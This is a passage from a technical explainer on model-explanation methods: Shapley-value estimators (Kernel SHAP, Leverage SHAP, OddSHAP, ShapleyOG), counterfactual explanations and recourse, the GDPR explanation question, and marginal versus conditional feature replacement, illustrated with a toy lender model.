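where C(M, |z′|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one. In practice this means that the fit must match those two values exactly, so φ₀ = v(no features) and the contributions add up to the difference between the two. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression on all the coalitions with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values.

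Unlike LIME's kernel, the Shapley kernel is symmetric and gives the most weight to coalitions that contain almost none or almost all of the features. With 15 features, a coalition of one or 14 features has weight 1/15, while a coalition of seven has weight 1/25,740.

For the lender, every coalition of one or two features has the same weight of 1/3, which makes the regression easy to solve by hand. The contributions must add up to 0.45. The coalition {A} has value 0.7, which suggests a contribution of 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25 for A. The coalition {B, C} has value 0.6, which suggests that B and C together contribute 0.15, leaving 0.3 for A. Because the weights are equal, the best fit for A is the average of 0.25 and 0.3, which is 0.275. The same steps give 0.175 for B and 0 for C. The three contributions already add up to 0.45, so they need no adjustment.

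With more features, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions, so the result is an estimate. Suppose the sample for the lender contains only {A}, {B} and {C}. Alone, these features raise the score by 0.25, 0.15 and 0, which add up to 0.4, 0.05 short of the total to be divided. The regression spreads the missing 0.05 equally and returns 0.267, 0.167 and 0.017. Payslips then seem to have raised the score slightly, although the lender never uses them. The estimates still add up to the correct total, so checking the sum would not reveal the error.

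Aanes (2026) points out in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* that this kind of error disappears when the sample includes every coalition. For models built from decision trees, Tree SHAP avoids sampling by computing exact Shapley values from the trees' splits and leaves. According to Sarpong and Commey, its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, not with the number of coalitions. But Tree SHAP needs access to the trees, so an investigator who can only query the model cannot use it.

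### Better estimates from fewer coalitions

The most effective improvement to Kernel SHAP, and one of the simplest, is to pair each sampled coalition with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the coalition removes. For the lender, the two pairs {A} with {B, C} and {B} with {A, C} are enough to give the exact SHAP values of 0.275, 0.175 and 0.

Researchers used such pairs for years without a general explanation for why they worked so well. In 2025 Mayer and Wüthrich proved that Kernel SHAP with pairs gives exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features, as in the lender's case. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) extended the result to all models in *PolySHAP*. They added interaction terms to the regression and proved that Kernel SHAP with pairs gives the same estimates as a regression that includes every two-feature interaction, without fitting those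 terms.

The reason is that Shapley values depend only on the difference between each coalition's value and its complement's, so adding the same amount to both has no effect on the Shapley values. For the lender, A's contribution is (0.45 + 0.7 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.275, where 0.7 and 0.6 are the values of {A} and {B, C}. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) used this property to build the OddSHAP estimator in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. OddSHAP first fits decision trees to the sampled values to find the most important interactions, then runs a regression that models only the differences between complementary coalitions.

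Another way to improve Kernel SHAP is to change which coalitions it samples. With 15 features, it draws coalitions of one feature four times as often as coalitions of seven. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) proposed Leverage SHAP, which makes every size equally likely. On average, it had about half the error of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the widely used SHAP software. They also proved that the number of coalitions needed for a nearly optimal fit grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

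OddSHAP improves on this further when it has enough coalitions. The table shows mean squared errors relative to Leverage SHAP at about 100 coalitions per feature, calculated from the results of Fumagalli and colleagues. Permutation sampling averages marginal contributions over randomly chosen orders. RegressionMSR, from 2025, fits decision trees to the values and corrects for the trees' errors.

| Estimator | Image model, 16 patches | Cancer data, 30 features | Crime data, 101 features |
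|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.29 | 9.4 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

With 10,000 coalitions, OddSHAP's error was 6 to 62 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the seven test problems in the main comparison. With fewer than about ten coalitions per feature, however, OddSHAP cannot fit the regression and returns its decision trees' estimates, which are no better than its competitors'.

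All of these estimators use a sampling plan fixed before any results are available. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) introduces an estimator that uses earlier results to choose the next samples. It keeps a running estimate of every coalition's value, with a measure of uncertainty, and picks the next pair of coalitions that should be most informative about the Shapley values. In tests on 15 prediction problems with 13 to 111 features, it had the lowest average error at every sample size from 256 to 8,192 coalitions. It matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the coalitions.

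Choosing the pairs takes extra computing time, so ShapleyOG helps only when the model is slow. When evaluating one coalition takes a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. When it takes a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG was on average more accurate than all its competitors in the same total time. Other estimators still did better on a few of the smaller problems, and Rundel and colleagues do not know why.

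### Choosing the background data

Better estimators come closer to the Shapley values of a given value function, but that function depends on the background data, so changing the data changes what the contributions measure. For the applicant (1,1,1), the lender's analyst could use all applicants as the background, only those the lender approved, or only those it refused.

| Background | Average score | A | B | C |
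|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0 |
| approved applicants only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| refused applicants only | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 |

When the background contains only approved applicants, the job gets no credit, even though the lender approves nobody without one. Every approved applicant has a job, so replacing this applicant's job with theirs changes nothing. The second row correctly explains why the applicant scored higher than other approved people, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know why the lender approved the applicant. The third row is more useful for that question.

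*The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends choosing the background deliberately for this reason. It treats every attribution as the answer to a contrastive question ("why this score, compared with those?") and breaks the calculation into comparisons with one background input at a time. The SHAP contributions are the averages of these comparisons. In the comparison with (0,1,0), the job gets the whole difference of 0.6. In the comparison with (1,0,1), the payment record gets the whole difference of 0.4. Compared with (0,0,0), the job gets 0.5 and the record 0.3, and compared with an identical applicant both get 0. The averages over the four are 0.275 for the job and 0.175 for the record, although no single comparison gives those numbers.

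The choice of data set matters less when the options are similar. *RelShap* (2026) reports a negligible difference between using the training data and the full data set, as long as the two have similar distributions. But a small random sample, even from a suitable data set, can differ from the whole enough to change an explanation.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this by running Kernel SHAP five times on the same model and inputs, each time with 100 freshly drawn background rows. They chose 100 because SHAP's tutorials commonly use it. On a large credit data set with ten features and a neural network model, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. This disagreement must come mainly from the background rows, because each run had a budget of 1,024 coalitions, which is all that ten features can form. Sampling coalitions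 more efficiently would therefore not remove it.

The problem was much less severe with the same kind of network on two smaller data sets, where the leading feature kept first place in about 96% to 97% of the runs. Rankings are also more fragile than the contributions themselves, because a tiny change can swap two features that are almost equally important. Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows. But computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, and explaining 9,000 credit applicants once with 100 rows already took Hwang's team about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

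A common way to avoid the randomness is to summarise the training data with K-Means, which groups similar rows and keeps one average row for each group. Repeated runs then agree much more closely, but using the average rows as the background changes the Shapley values. For a decision tree on the same credit data, Hwang and colleagues compared each explanation's top three features with those obtained using the full training data. The two lists differed by more than a preset threshold in 89% of comparisons for K-Means, but in only 6% for randomly drawn rows.

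## Nearest counterfactuals: the smallest change that alters the decision

LIME and SHAP both describe a score, so a reader cannot tell from their numbers whether changing one feature would change the decision. For the lender's applicant (1,1,1), SHAP assigns 0.275 to the job and 0.175 to the clean payment record. These values don't show that losing the job would lead to a refusal but losing the clean record would not.

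In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to a person with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation lists the features behind the score, other values for them, and the score the model would have returned with those values and everything else unchanged. Ideally, the new values differ as little as possible from the person's own.

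In 2013, David Martens and Foster Provost had already looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page "adult". Wachter and colleagues extended the idea to numerical features and wrote for people affected by automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. They don't need to understand the model to do any of these.

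### The search

The search looks for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's score for the changed input, y′ is the desired score, and d measures the distance from the original input x. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving away. When λ is small, the cheapest choice is to stay put. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to y′.

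Suppose a model uses only income, measured in units of £10,000, and gives a score of 0.1 per unit. The applicant earns £30,000, the target score is 0.5, and the distance is the number of units by which income changes. Setting the slope of the objective to zero gives x′ = 5 − 50/λ whenever λ is above 25.

| λ | Income found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or less | £30,000 | 0.3 |
| 50 | £40,000 | 0.4 |
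| 100 | £45,000 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | £49,500 | 0.495 |

The answer approaches £50,000 but never reaches it, so a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would still refuse an applicant who followed the last row. The search should therefore aim slightly past the threshold.

A neural network's score can rise and fall many times between two inputs, so a search that only moves to lower values of the objective can get stuck in a local minimum. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

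An appendix to their paper compares the counterfactual with a local surrogate such as LIME's, using a curve with one variable and a target score of −10 or below. A straight line that matches the curve at the starting point predicts −10 at x = −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. The counterfactual, x = 2.15, does meet the target. But it gives no information about the slope at the starting point, so it can't replace the surrogate for someone who wants to know the slope.

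### Searching with queries alone

Wachter and colleagues minimised the objective with Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. Here it adjusts the input instead of the weights, which stay fixed. Adam needs the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which normally requires white-box access. So despite the paper's title, the company that runs the search normally needs access to the model's internals, although the person who receives the explanation does not.

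Only the minimisation for a given λ uses gradients. Raising λ, restarting and measuring distance need only the model's outputs. An investigator who can only query the model can estimate each slope by changing one feature slightly and querying again, which takes one extra query per feature at every step. This fails for decision trees because a small change usually leaves the score the same.

Random sampling can find counterfactuals without using slopes. Growing Spheres, a method from 2017, queries random points in a ball around the input and shrinks the ball until every sampled point has the original class. It then samples successive rings outward until it finds a point with a different class. It takes the closest such point and restores features to their original values where doing so keeps the new class. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026)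 ran it with its default of 2,000 points per ring. Random sampling can miss a closer counterfactual, so the result may not be the nearest one.

### Measuring distance

"Nearest" depends on how the search compares a change in income with a change in age. Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

which adds up the changes in all the features after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD. To find the MAD, take the feature's median, measure how far each person is from it, and take the median of those distances. For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 200 thousand pounds, the median is 30, the distances are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 170, and the MAD is 10. The standard deviation is about 69, almost entirely because of the one large income. Dividing by the MAD makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot between people.

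The formula fails for a yes/no feature if more than half of the people have the same value, because the feature's MAD is then zero. Such features need a different scale.

Measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes also tends to give short explanations, which change few features. Suppose a score must rise by 0.5, and it rises by 0.2 for each unit of one feature and by 0.1 for each unit of another. The smallest change is then 2.5 units of the first feature and none of the second. If the distance is the sum of squared changes instead, the smallest change is two units of the first and one of the second, because squaring makes one large change count for more than two smaller ones.

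### The law-school example

Wachter and colleagues demonstrated these effects with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), score on the LSAT entrance exam, and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for Black. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict 0, which means an average grade.

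The table gives each student's GPA, LSAT score and race, in that order, followed by the answers under three versions of the search.

| Prediction | Actual values | Squared distance | Squared distance, race fixed at 0 or 1 | MAD distance, race fixed at 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0, white | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 1.5, 38.4, white | 3.1, 34.0, white |
| 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0, white | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | −1.6, 45.9, white | 3.7, 32.4, white |
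| −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0, Black | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5, Black | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3, white | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 | 8.4, 20.6, white | 2.7, 34.9, white |

With a plain squared distance, the search treats race as an ordinary number and returns impossible values such as 0.3 and −0.4. To prevent this, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer answer. The search then changed GPA instead and returned values such as −1.6 and 8.4. GPA covers a much narrower range than the LSAT, so even a change that is very large for GPA adds little to a plain squared distance.

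Dividing by the MAD corrects this. The first student's explanation becomes "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". This LSAT score is five points below the student's real one because the original prediction was above average. The two Black students would need higher LSAT scores and would also have to be white.

These two answers are evidence that the network's predictions for the Black students depend on race. If the same change in LSAT score had been enough by itself, the nearest answer would have left race unchanged. This reasoning holds only if the search found the nearest answer, because a poor search can include unnecessary changes. Wachter and colleagues add that such dependence does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

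They also warn that a counterfactual that omits race does not show that race was irrelevant, even for that one person. The white students' explanations, for example, don't mention race, although the same network produced all five predictions. To look for systematic bias, they recommend statistical analysis of many decisions.

The answers for the Black students are useless as advice because they change the students' race. The search with race fixed at 1 would have shown what LSAT score they needed as Black students, but the paper reports only the closer answer.

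### The lender's applicant

With the lender's threshold of 0.5, only one of the three single-feature changes to the applicant (1,1,1) leads to a refusal.

| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A, job, from 1 to 0 | 0.3 | refuse |
| B, clean record, from 1 to 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| C, payslips, from 1 to 0 | 0.9 | approve |

The nearest counterfactual changes only the job: "If you had not had a job, the lender would have refused you." It leaves out the payment record, which has a positive SHAP value and adds 0.4 to this applicant's score. Because the job alone determines this lender's decisions, none of its nearest counterfactuals includes the payment record.

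The objective gives the same answer if f is the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), the target is 0, and each changed feature adds 1 to the distance. The objective is then λ with no change, 1 if A changes, and λ + 1 if B or C changes. Minimizing it leaves the input unchanged when λ is below 1 and changes A when λ is above 1.

Using the score instead can give a wrong answer. With a target of 0.49, just below the threshold, changing B gives 0.5 and misses by 0.01, while changing A gives 0.3 and misses by 0.19. Both changes have the same distance, so the search selects B at every λ, even though the lender would still approve the applicant after that change. The squared penalty depends only on how far the score is from the target, not on which side of the threshold it falls. When a score moves in jumps, the search also has to check the decision.

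Counterfactuals also depend on the threshold, which has no effect on SHAP values for the score. If the lender raised the threshold to 0.6, losing either the job or the clean record would lead to a refusal, and the applicant would have two equally near counterfactuals.

The changed input (0,1,1), with payslips but no job, is off-manifold. The nearest realistic counterfactual is (0,1,0), which changes two features. Minimizing distance alone does not ensure plausibility, so plausibility must be required separately.

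### Changes a person can make

An applicant can't act on a counterfactual that changes their age or race. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) therefore varies only the features a person can change and holds the rest fixed. It covers linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a coefficient, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. The method scores possible actions by difficulty and looks for the least difficult set that flips the decision.

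It does this with integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some or all of the quantities must be whole numbers. Numerical features such as income move in fixed steps, which don't affect the result if they are fine enough. The solver either finds the smallest change that would alter the decision or proves that none exists, in which case the person has no recourse. A random search cannot prove this, because it may have missed a counterfactual that exists.

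Suppose the applicant the lender refused, (0,0,0), is too ill to work, so A has to stay at 0. The lender's model scores the four combinations of B and C at 0.1 or 0.3, which is too low for approval, so this person has no recourse, however well they pay their bills.

The integer program needs the model's coefficients. For a linear model that returns its score, anyone can work them out with one more query than there are features. This doesn't work for more complicated models.

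### Several different answers

A single counterfactual may require a change that a particular person can't make, so Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, searches for a set of counterfactuals at once. It rewards counterfactuals that change the decision, stay close to the original input and differ from one another. For two counterfactuals, the reward for differing is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², where D is the distance between them. This is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and close to 1 if they are far apart.

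Diversity helps only if there are several ways to change the decision. At the lender's original threshold, every way to get approved includes having a job, so a second counterfactual could only add an unnecessary change. At 0.6, a diverse set for the applicant (1,1,1) would include the lost job and the missed payment as separate counterfactuals.

### Guaranteed minimality

Neither random restarts nor random sampling can guarantee that no closer counterfactual exists. MACE, which Karimi and colleagues published in 2020, translates the model into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any input within a given distance receives a different decision. If the solver finds one, MACE tries a smaller distance, and if the solver proves that none exists, MACE tries a larger one. Repeating these steps brings the answer as close to the true minimum as the user wants. However, writing the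 formula requires access to the model's internals.

An investigator who can only query the model must try every closer input to guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest one. For a model with 25 yes/no features, checking every change to three or fewer features takes 2,625 queries, which is often feasible. A numerical feature can take so many values that trying them all is impractical.

Ignatiev and colleagues compared search methods with a solver that guarantees a slightly different kind of minimality, in which every change in the answer is needed, though another answer may have fewer changes. If either a higher income alone or lower debt and a longer job history together would secure a loan, the second option is minimal in this sense even though it changes two features. The comparison used 3,755 predictions from 21 data sets, for two kinds of model. The table shows averages.

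| Method | Features changed, tree models | Seconds | Features changed, neural networks | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 1.97 | 2.1 | 2.06 | 0.31 |
| DiCE, random sampling | 2.31 | 0.48 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.51 | 5.5 | 9.84 | 27.6 |
| Wachter's objective | 20.6 | 41.1 | 20.1 | 4.2 |

DiCE nearly matched the solver with 1,000 random samples per search and was faster on the tree models. In about 20% of the comparisons on neural networks, it changed fewer features than the solver.

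The last row makes Wachter's method look worse than it is. Ignatiev and colleagues used one software implementation, which minimises the total size of the changes rather than their number. They also set the target probability to 1, far higher than needed to change a decision. They caution against reading the results as a general ranking.

### Five meanings of "counterfactual"

Even if the search is perfect, the resulting counterfactual can be ambiguous. A refused applicant told "you would have been approved with a job" might conclude that a job guarantees approval for anyone, or only that it would have been enough in their own case. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define nine properties that an explanation method could have and derive five types of counterfactual from them. They distinguish necessary reasons, which are values the person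 has now whose absence would change the decision, from sufficient reasons, which are values whose presence would change it.

If the lender raises its threshold to 0.6, it approves only people with both a job and a clean record. The table lists the shortest reason of each type for an applicant refused under this threshold, (0,1,0), who has a clean record but no job or payslips.

| Type | Requirement | Answer |
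|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | every input without these values gets a different decision | none exists |
| Sceptical necessary | replacing exactly these values, with any others, changes this person's decision | no job |
| Global sufficient | every input with these values gets a different decision | a job and a clean record |
| Sceptical sufficient | as above, but using only values this person lacks | none exists |
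| Credulous sufficient | giving this person these new values changes their decision | a job |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that all distance-based methods, including Wachter's and DiCE, produce credulous sufficient reasons, the weakest type. For example, having a job would get this applicant approved, but another person with a job and a missed payment would still be refused.

They also prove that no method can have all the attractive properties. For example, no method can always find an answer while also listing only values the person lacks and guaranteeing a different decision for everyone with those values. In the lender example, any guarantee of approval has to mention the clean record, which this applicant already has.

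Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons suit people best when they exist, because they are usually shorter and fewer. They rely on earlier psychological research that found people prefer concise explanations, and did not test their claim on users. A person with many options also can't learn from a necessary reason such as "no job" which one to choose.

Ignatiev and colleagues keep the sufficient form but add the conditions that make it reliable. Their explanations list the features to change and the features that must stay as they are, and any feature not listed is free to vary. At the 0.6 threshold, the refused applicant would learn that a job leads to approval as long as the payment record stays clean, whatever happens to the payslips. This guarantee also covers the realistic case in which payslips arrive with the job. The job and the clean record together form the global sufficient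 reason in the table.

The extra conditions can make an explanation much longer. In the tests, the average explanation for a tree model changed two features and held eight fixed. For neural networks, it changed two and held about 21 fixed.

A stricter reading, which Ignatiev and colleagues take from the logic of counterfactual statements, requires all the nearest counterfactuals, not just one. They measured distance by the number of changed features and tried to list every nearest counterfactual for the tree models, treating values between the same two tree thresholds as one. The search hit its five-minute limit for 428 of the 3,755 predictions. For the rest, the median number of nearest counterfactuals was 19 and the maximum was 17,697. A method that reports a single nearest counterfactual has therefore often picked it from many, by a rule the recipient never sees.

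### What European law requires

Shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, Wachter and colleagues concluded that it contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, in the non-binding preamble. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues read this as requiring only a general description of the system, so a company could give everyone the same one. They also found no explicit link between this information and the right to contest a decision under Article 22.

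They therefore recommended that companies go beyond what the law requires and provide counterfactuals on request, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even if a human had taken part. Providing a few counterfactuals would also reveal less about a company's trade secrets than disclosing its algorithm would.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case about the Austrian customer's refused phone contract (C-203/22), the Court of Justice interprets the GDPR more broadly. It holds that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. That right is mainly meant to let them express their view and contest the decision.

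The Court was less firm about telling people how variations in their data would have changed the result. It said that the Vienna court that had referred the case "could, inter alia, find" such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible. This wording permits this kind of explanation but does not require it, and the formal ruling at the end of the judgment does not mention it.

A single nearest counterfactual probably wouldn't be enough either. The lender's statement about the job leaves out the payment record, which the lender also used, and the Court of Justice wants people to understand which of their data went into the decision. A list of several variations and their results would come closer to that standard, especially if it included changes that affect the score but not the decision.

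The facts of the case show why the explanation has to come from the model that made the decision. According to the Vienna court, the information from Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer had very good credit, but the actual assessment led to the refusal. The Court of Justice held that the firm must explain how it arrived at the actual result.

Updating the model can cause a similar mismatch. Wachter and colleagues recommended computing counterfactuals at the time of the decision or keeping a copy of the model to compute them later. They also suggested that a company could promise by contract to give the better decision to anyone who makes the stated changes within a set period. Without such a promise, an applicant could make all the changes and then be assessed by a different model.

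## What replaces a removed feature

An attribution method needs a rule for filling in removed features, and its value function is that rule. Searching for a counterfactual requires no such rule, because a counterfactual is a complete input. In the table of the three common rules, S is the set of features kept, x is the input to explain, and "rest" marks the removed features.

| Rule | Value of the coalition S | What the user must supply |
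|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(x_S, b_rest) | one reference input b |
| Marginal replacement | average of f(x_S, z_rest) over the background rows z | background data |
| Conditional replacement | average of f(z) over the real inputs z that match x on S | knowledge of which values occur together |

A fixed baseline needs the fewest queries, one per coalition, but the result depends on which reference input the user picks. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, see this freedom as an advantage. The baseline for a refused applicant can match that person on everything they cannot change, so that the refusal is attributed only to features they can change. If the refused applicant (0,0,0) is too ill to work, a comparison with (0,1,0) attributes the whole shortfall of 0.2 to the missed payments. But the user has to remember which baseline they chose,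 and sometimes no single choice stands out. Marginal replacement avoids this choice by averaging over many baselines.

Marginal replacement also has two versions, one that takes all the removed values from the same background row and one that draws each value separately. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two features, which are both 0 in half the rows and both 1 in the other half. The model's output for the input (1,1) is 1. Its average output is 0.5 over whole rows but 0.25 over separate draws, so each feature's attribution is 0.25 with whole rows and 0.375 with separate draws.

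### Conditional replacement for the lender

For the applicant (1,1,1), conditional replacement finds the value of keeping payslips (C) by averaging the scores of the real applicants who have payslips. They all have jobs and score 0.9 or 0.5, so the average is 0.7.

| Features kept | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.7 |
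| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| all three | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two columns differ only where the coalition contains C but not A, but this difference changes the contributions from 0.275, 0.175 and 0 to 0.133, 0.183 and 0.133.

The lender's formula does not contain payslips (C), so their share must come from the data. In three of the six possible orders, payslips are added before the job. They add 0.25 if they come first and 0.3 if they come just after the clean record, because they show that the applicant has a job. In the other three orders, the job is already known and payslips add nothing. The average is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.3) / 6 = 0.133. The job gets the same share because it adds nothing once payslips have shown that the applicant has one.

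The clean record's Shapley value rises slightly, although the record itself hasn't changed. It contributes 0.15 when added first and 0.2 when added after either of the other two features. Because two features now reveal employment, the clean record comes first in a third of the orders instead of half.

### Setting an input as an intervention

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as an approximation, which is exact when features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that marginal replacement is the right definition.

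Their argument starts by separating a person's real features from the values that someone enters into the model. Typing 1 in the lender's employment field gives nobody a job, and it does not change what is in the payslips field. The program computes the score from the fields alone. The fields are therefore causes of the score, whatever causes what among real applicants. Keeping the features in S means setting their fields to the applicant's values, which is an intervention. The other fields stay as they would have been anyway, with their usual correlations among themselves. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(·) marks a value that someone sets rather than observes, this gives

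E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The right-hand side uses marginal replacement. Conditional replacement instead uses E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average score among people with the values x_S, which also reflects everything else these people have in common.

A model with two yes/no features is enough to prove that the difference matters. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and let the two features always be equal, with 0 and 1 equally common. The model ignores x₂. Under conditional replacement, the value of the empty coalition is 1/2, the value of {x₁} is x₁, and the value of {x₂} is x₂, because observing the second feature reveals the first. With both features kept, the value is x₁. The Shapley value of the unused feature is therefore

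φ₂ = ½[(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − x₁)] = x₂/2 − ¼,

which is ¼ for the input (1,1) and −¼ for (0,0), and never zero. Under marginal replacement, x₂ adds nothing to either coalition and gets zero.

Under conditional replacement, x₂ can receive credit even though it never changes the model's output, because it does change the value function. Janzing and colleagues explain that this is consistent with Shapley's theorem, which guarantees zero credit only for a player who never adds anything to the value function.

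Each value function has its own Shapley values, so Sundararajan and Najmi do not consider the uniqueness theorem a reason to prefer any particular method. They prove a uniqueness result for the fixed-baseline version, using conditions that refer to the model itself. One condition is that a feature the model never uses gets a contribution of zero. Another is that if the score never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its contribution. The user still has to choose the baseline.

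Conditional replacement can violate both conditions. Suppose the score is 100x + y and the inputs (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common. For (1,0), y contributes about +16, and for (1,1) it contributes about −8, although raising y from 0 to 1 always raises the score by 1. Among these inputs, y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so conditional replacement attributes part of x's effect to y.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If every number in a person's record is unique in the data, as exact measurements often are, keeping any one feature leaves only that person to average over. The first feature added gets the whole difference between that person's prediction and the average prediction, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same contribution, whatever the model does. The usual remedy is to average over similar people, but then the result depends on what counts as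 similar. Sundararajan and Najmi tried two settings on a model of diabetes progression and got different attributions. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional replacement also credited the other seven.

### The case for conditional values

A defender of conditional replacement can accept the two-feature proof and deny that it shows a fault. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue that the information a model uses matters, regardless of which fields it comes from. Two models that give every real input the same score get the same conditional values, so the second lender, which scores payslips instead of employment, also gets 0.133, 0.183 and 0.133. Marginal replacement gives that lender's job 0 and its payslips 0.275. The disagreement comes entirely from off-manifold inputs such as (1,1,0), where a learned model can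 behave erratically enough to spoil an explanation.

Frye and colleagues show why this could matter for discrimination. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Marginal replacement gave sex an overall contribution of zero in the second version, but conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both. An auditor who saw only the marginal values might have concluded that the second version no longer discriminated by sex.

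Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite error, that a conditional value can make a model appear to use a protected feature when it does not. Both worries are justified, because a conditional value cannot show whether a model is reconstructing a person's sex from other fields or using a legitimate feature that happens to differ between men and women.

Frye and colleagues also tested whether conditional values reflect how much information each feature carries about the outcome. They trained a model to predict from ten yes/no facts, mostly about other drugs, whether a person had taken LSD. Then they trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of these features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The original model's conditional values closely matched these gains, so they are a good guide to which features predict the outcome. How a particular model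 computes its score is a separate question.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, proposed several ways to estimate the conditional averages. One assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which gives the averages by formula. Another gives most weight to the training examples closest to the input on the kept features. In their hardest test, with ten skewed features, the best method used similar examples when at most three features were kept and the normal distribution otherwise. Its average error was 0.20, compared with 1.18 for ordinary Kernel SHAP. However, Aas and colleagues measured error against the exact conditional values, so the low error doesn't show that those are the right values to estimate.

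The choice between conditional and marginal replacement can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a mortgage-default model on 28 features of customers' bank transactions and sorted the features into 12 groups by correlation. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under conditional replacement but lowered it most under marginal replacement.

Grouping features can also reduce the disagreement. Aas and colleagues add up the contributions within each group. In the lender's case, the job and payslips together get 0.267 under conditional replacement and 0.275 under marginal replacement. If the lender's analyst treats the two as a single feature from the start, both rules give 0.275, and neither uses an impossible input. This works because the combined feature is independent of the payment record, but most real data can't be split into independent groups so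 easily.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) suggest in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither rule is right in general. Marginal replacement is true to the model, so it suits a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank's program refused them. A scientist who uses a model only to learn about the world is better served by conditional replacement, which is true to the data. *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations* describes the same choice as a trade-off between causality and "cotenability", meaning that the values in an input can occur together.

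Chen and colleagues tested each half of the suggestion. For the first half, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one at a time, to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking used marginal Shapley values. This result was almost certain in advance because, for a linear score, a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the score changes when that feature is set to its average.

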